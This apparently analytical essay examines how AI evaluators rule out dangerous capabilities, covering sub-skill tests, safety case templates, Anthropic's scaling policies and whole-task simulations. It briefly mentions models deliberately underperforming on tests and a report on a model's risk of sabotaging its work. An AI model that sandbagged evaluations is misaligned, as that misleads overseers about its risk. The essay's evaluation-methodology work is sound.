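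Forecasts based on a failed sub-skill test may also be unreliable. Early safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on a gap between a precursor skill and the dangerous capability. But a better training method or a new way of prompting could improve both at once, even without more computing power.

For some tests, a failure is strong evidence by most standards that the model lacks the capability. In the 5% case above, it cuts the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to 1.4%. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore too pessimistic about such tests when they conclude that a failure to elicit a capability isn't, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it. Their argument is more convincing as a warning that evaluators don't know which case they are in. An evaluator who considers 5% and 50% equally likely should use the average, 27.5%, which puts the chance after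 a failure at about 7%.

The argument is also stronger for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to find what attackers could get out of a model, and evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. They lose those advantages if the developer releases the weights or somebody steals them. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that training a model on good examples may expose hidden abilities, but evaluators have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented.

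### Wrong bottlenecks, new tools and combined models

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that bottleneck assessments have several limits, including that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. In its example, experts agree that coming up with ideas for new biological threats is a bottleneck, and a model fails a test of this, but the model could still help an attacker in ways nobody tested.

Another limit is that tools change quickly. A model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass the same assessment with tools released later. In the calculation, the share of capable models that fail an old test taken without tools can therefore grow after the evaluation is finished, even if the models stay the same.

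Assessments also usually examine one model at a time. Suppose one model has good ideas but can't work out the details, and another has the opposite strengths. Each would correctly be found to lack its weak skill, but an attacker could take ideas from the first and have the second work out the details. To rule out a capability for an attacker, evaluators therefore have to consider every model the attacker can use, including those from other companies.

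When a novice with a model performs well below expert level, evaluators may take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. As the Forum points out, setting the pass mark there also assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. But the attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices was far from an expert.

### Where sub-skill tests work well

Sub-skill tests still have large practical advantages. Evaluators can run many of them automatically and repeat them whenever a model or its tools change. The tests are also relatively safe, since a hacking challenge on an isolated machine threatens no real company and a question about a failed laboratory procedure doesn't require anyone to handle a pathogen. Developers can also use the results to decide where to concentrate their safeguards, even when the results don't establish whether a model can do the whole task.

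A failed sub-skill test is most informative when the harder task can't be done without the step being tested, because a model capable of the task would then fail only if evaluators elicited the skill poorly. Evaluators can look for such steps by describing what a step must achieve instead of how people usually achieve it. For example, a thief who wants to sell a company's data has to obtain a copy of it, but doesn't have to write an exploit, since the thief could log in with a stolen password.

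Testing the harder capability directly has the disadvantage that it takes more work. Evaluators need only a vulnerable program to test whether a model can write an exploit, but to test whether it can obtain the data, they need a realistic company network with passwords to steal and employees to deceive. Allowing more routes brings the test closer to a simulation of the whole attack.

### How a safety case justifies its tests

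A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an "inability argument", in which the developer argues that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. To support this, the developer lists the capabilities the system must not have and gives evidence that it lacks each one.

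*Safety case template for frontier AI*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this argument to hacking. It gives developers a structure to follow but reports no test results. In its main example, the developer must show that a model can't raise a person without technical training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the model on one set of challenges that involve finding flaws and another that involves exploiting them.

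The tests are adequate if failure to beat the pass mark in either set "implies that the risk model in C3.1 is of no concern", where C3.1 is the claim about the untrained person. This condition is a formal version of the rule-out inference's first premise. As worded, failing one set is enough, so a model that was excellent at exploiting flaws but poor at finding them would count as safe. But the untrained person could look up a published flaw in software that the infrastructure's owners had never updated, then use the model to exploit it.

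The template allows two justifications for the choice of challenges. The first is that they are "similar to the necessary steps in this risk model", which requires an argument that the steps are necessary. The second is that they strongly predict success for some other reason. This depends only on correlation, which was weak when Apollo Research checked its own tests.

The pass mark must separate scores that correspond to different levels of practical help for different attackers. The template recommends setting it by measuring how well untrained people and apprentices do with only an internet search. If nobody can run that experiment, experts can estimate the results.

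The template also lists ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and scores on separate tasks might not reflect how skills work together. It recommends outside checks on the choice of tasks. But it offers no evidence for one important assumption, that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks.

To keep the work manageable, developers can test the "easiest" threats first. According to the template, a model that can't help with basic attacks probably can't help with harder ones. But tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for models, so evaluators would have to check the order of difficulty before relying on it. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model. Its stated limitations are that harm could spread before anyone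 responds and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

### How Anthropic words a rule-out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had unusually explicit rules for ruling out a capability. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as new prompting methods. This required four things:

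- a compelling case that Anthropic had identified the most likely and serious threats, and that no untested threat carried substantial risk
- tests that provided "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills"
- a demonstration that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model
- an informal forecast of how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests.

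If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. This rule helps when evaluators know they are uncertain, but not when they are confident about a bottleneck and wrong.

The policy included two capability thresholds for AI research. The lower one was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. If a model couldn't perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that "sufficient to rule out" both capabilities.

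Failing a wide range of long software tasks is fairly strong evidence that a system falls below the lower threshold, since a researcher who can't do such tasks would struggle in the job. It is weaker evidence for the higher threshold, because a system that fails them could conceivably still speed up research by trying thousands of small changes to a training program and keeping the best. Nobody has shown that this would produce a dramatic acceleration, but failure on software tasks alone doesn't rule it out.

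Confidence that models lacked the harder capability fell as they improved. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the lower AI research threshold, but stated that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It added that the judgement required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

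Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer specifies which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

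The new thresholds mostly describe results. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". A model could meet this threshold without reasoning like a human expert, for instance by using specialist tools. The wording is still based on the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier, although "currently" allows for that to change.

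In its reports on individual models, Anthropic applies this threshold with more hedging than the word "rule-out" suggests. Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

MCNAIR agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short, but its review found weaknesses in the evidence. The expert assessments may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, people could spend two to three hours, while the model was limited to a million tokens, worth about $50. MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It found no sign that outside evaluators had checked the chemical and biological results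 before release.

### Whether a bypass counts as a capability

Some people would say that a model doesn't really have a capability if it gets the result by bypassing the expected sub-skill. This dispute is partly about an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*).

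Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But babies stare longer, as if surprised, when researchers show them puppet shows in which an object floats without support. They seem to know something about gravity that they are too clumsy to show when they handle toys. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

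Removing an obstacle changed the conclusion about babies and strengthened the one about chimpanzees. Firestone recommends the same kind of "species-fair" comparison between people and machines. A failed test is stronger evidence of a missing ability when the evaluator has seriously tried to remove other possible causes.

Millière and Rathkopf make a similar point by comparing a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from nerves. They think researchers are quick to suspect the first problem in language models and slow to suspect the second. In one dispute, language models did well at continuing patterns of letters but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did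 badly without a code interpreter.

In that example, the interpreter removes an obstacle if the test is meant to measure analogy, but it does the counting for the model if the test is meant to measure counting. Whether a tool reveals an ability or replaces it therefore depends on which ability the evaluator wants to measure.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be general. They would accept an unfamiliar method of addition if it were general, but not a giant table of memorised sums, which fails on any sum it doesn't contain. On this view, a model can show real competence through an unusual method, though not by recalling a single answer.

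This is a sensible way to decide what a model understands, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If the table contains the one sum that somebody needs, its failure on all the others won't matter to that person. Likewise, an attacker can use a model that remembers one exploit if that exploit works on the target.

### Results for misuse, mechanisms for forecasts

An assessment of misuse should define the capability by what a particular actor can achieve with the model. Suppose one model remembers exploits for 40 old flaws, and another can work out how to exploit flaws in general. Both get full marks on a test built from those 40 flaws, and both are useful today to someone attacking computers that still have one of them.

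Forecasts for next year would have to differ for the two models, because the first becomes less useful as companies fix the old flaws, while the second can move on to new ones. A forecaster can't tell them apart from the test result alone and needs to know how each model succeeded.

The same applies to forecasts based on failed tests. If a model lacks a skill that a tool could supply, it may suddenly become more dangerous when someone releases that tool. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the danger depends on how much each attempt costs and whether the attacker can recognise a success. A sub-skill score that stays at zero would not warn evaluators of an increase in either danger.

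To choose safeguards, developers also need to know how the model solves the task. Turning off web search won't help if the model remembers the exploit, and removing a tool from the developer's website does little if users can connect their own copy.

### Listing the routes

One easy fix is to list, beside each supposed bottleneck, ways to get the same result without the skill. For exploit writing, the list might include downloading a published exploit, buying one, asking a model to recall one, or getting in with a stolen password. Evaluators can then check which of these the actor could use. A separate team should try to add to the list, because the people who chose a bottleneck probably have a particular method in mind.

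Listing the ways a model could bypass a sub-skill can lower the chance of overlooking one, but no list will be complete. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, imagine a language model that has also trained on genetic data and notices a biological threat that human experts would miss. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat running out of ideas as proof that no other routes exist.

Evaluators can get a better estimate by testing models on a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. They would select the models that complete the whole task, then count how many fail the sub-skill test. If none of 20 successful models failed it, the true share of successful models that fail could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), which would leave a 3.7% chance in the earlier example. They would need 59 successful models with no failures to lower the upper limit to 5%.

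That calculation treats the models as independent, but many share training data and methods. The safe task may also have fewer bypasses than the dangerous one. The share could rise with later models, since the strongest models tested on CADET generally depended less on having the answer to any single step. Even a rough count would be better than assuming, without saying so, that the share is zero.

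### Tools, budgets and expiry dates

Evaluators should also give the model the tools and budget that the relevant actor would have. Some models that can do the harder task but would otherwise fail the sub-skill test will then pass it. This matters most where extra attempts help a lot, as in hacking. The Forum recommends matching the testing effort to the attacker, from novices with common tools to well-funded groups that can remove a model's safety training. Testing every model as though a government were attacking with it would be expensive and would exaggerate the risk from novices.

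The conclusion should also have an expiry date, as the Forum suggests, because people often find better ways to use a model in the months after its release. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation, or sooner if a model became notably more capable. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months.

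Six months can be too long to wait before retesting, since the AI solutions to Erdős problem 728 and the unit distance problem came less than six months apart. A new tool can also make a result out of date immediately, so evaluators should name events that would require an early retest, such as the release of software that supplies the missing skill.

An expiry date is useful only if the developer can still act when it arrives, which is difficult once people have downloaded the weights. Before releasing them, a developer would have to consider the tools and methods likely to appear while people might still be using the model.

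### Testing the whole task

The most direct fix is to simulate the whole task, or as much of it as is safe, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a sub-skill that evaluators assume is necessary. A simulation can also reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as when a model can complete each step but can't connect them.

Evaluators need to do the same calculation for a failed simulation as for a failed sub-skill test. The large trial of novices in a laboratory had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Suppose evaluators had put the chance of such an effect at 20%, and a trial of a model with no effect would find nothing 95% of the time. Finding nothing would lower their estimate only to about 14%. A model's failure on a cheap test of a step that really has no substitute could be far more reassuring.

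Simulations are therefore most valuable when evaluators doubt their list of bottlenecks and can include enough participants or runs to detect a real effect. Sub-skill tests can help evaluators decide when to run a simulation, and can suggest why people failed. But the simulation's rules must allow any method that a real attacker could use. Forbidding published exploits, outside software or a second model would reintroduce the bottleneck that the evaluators had assumed.
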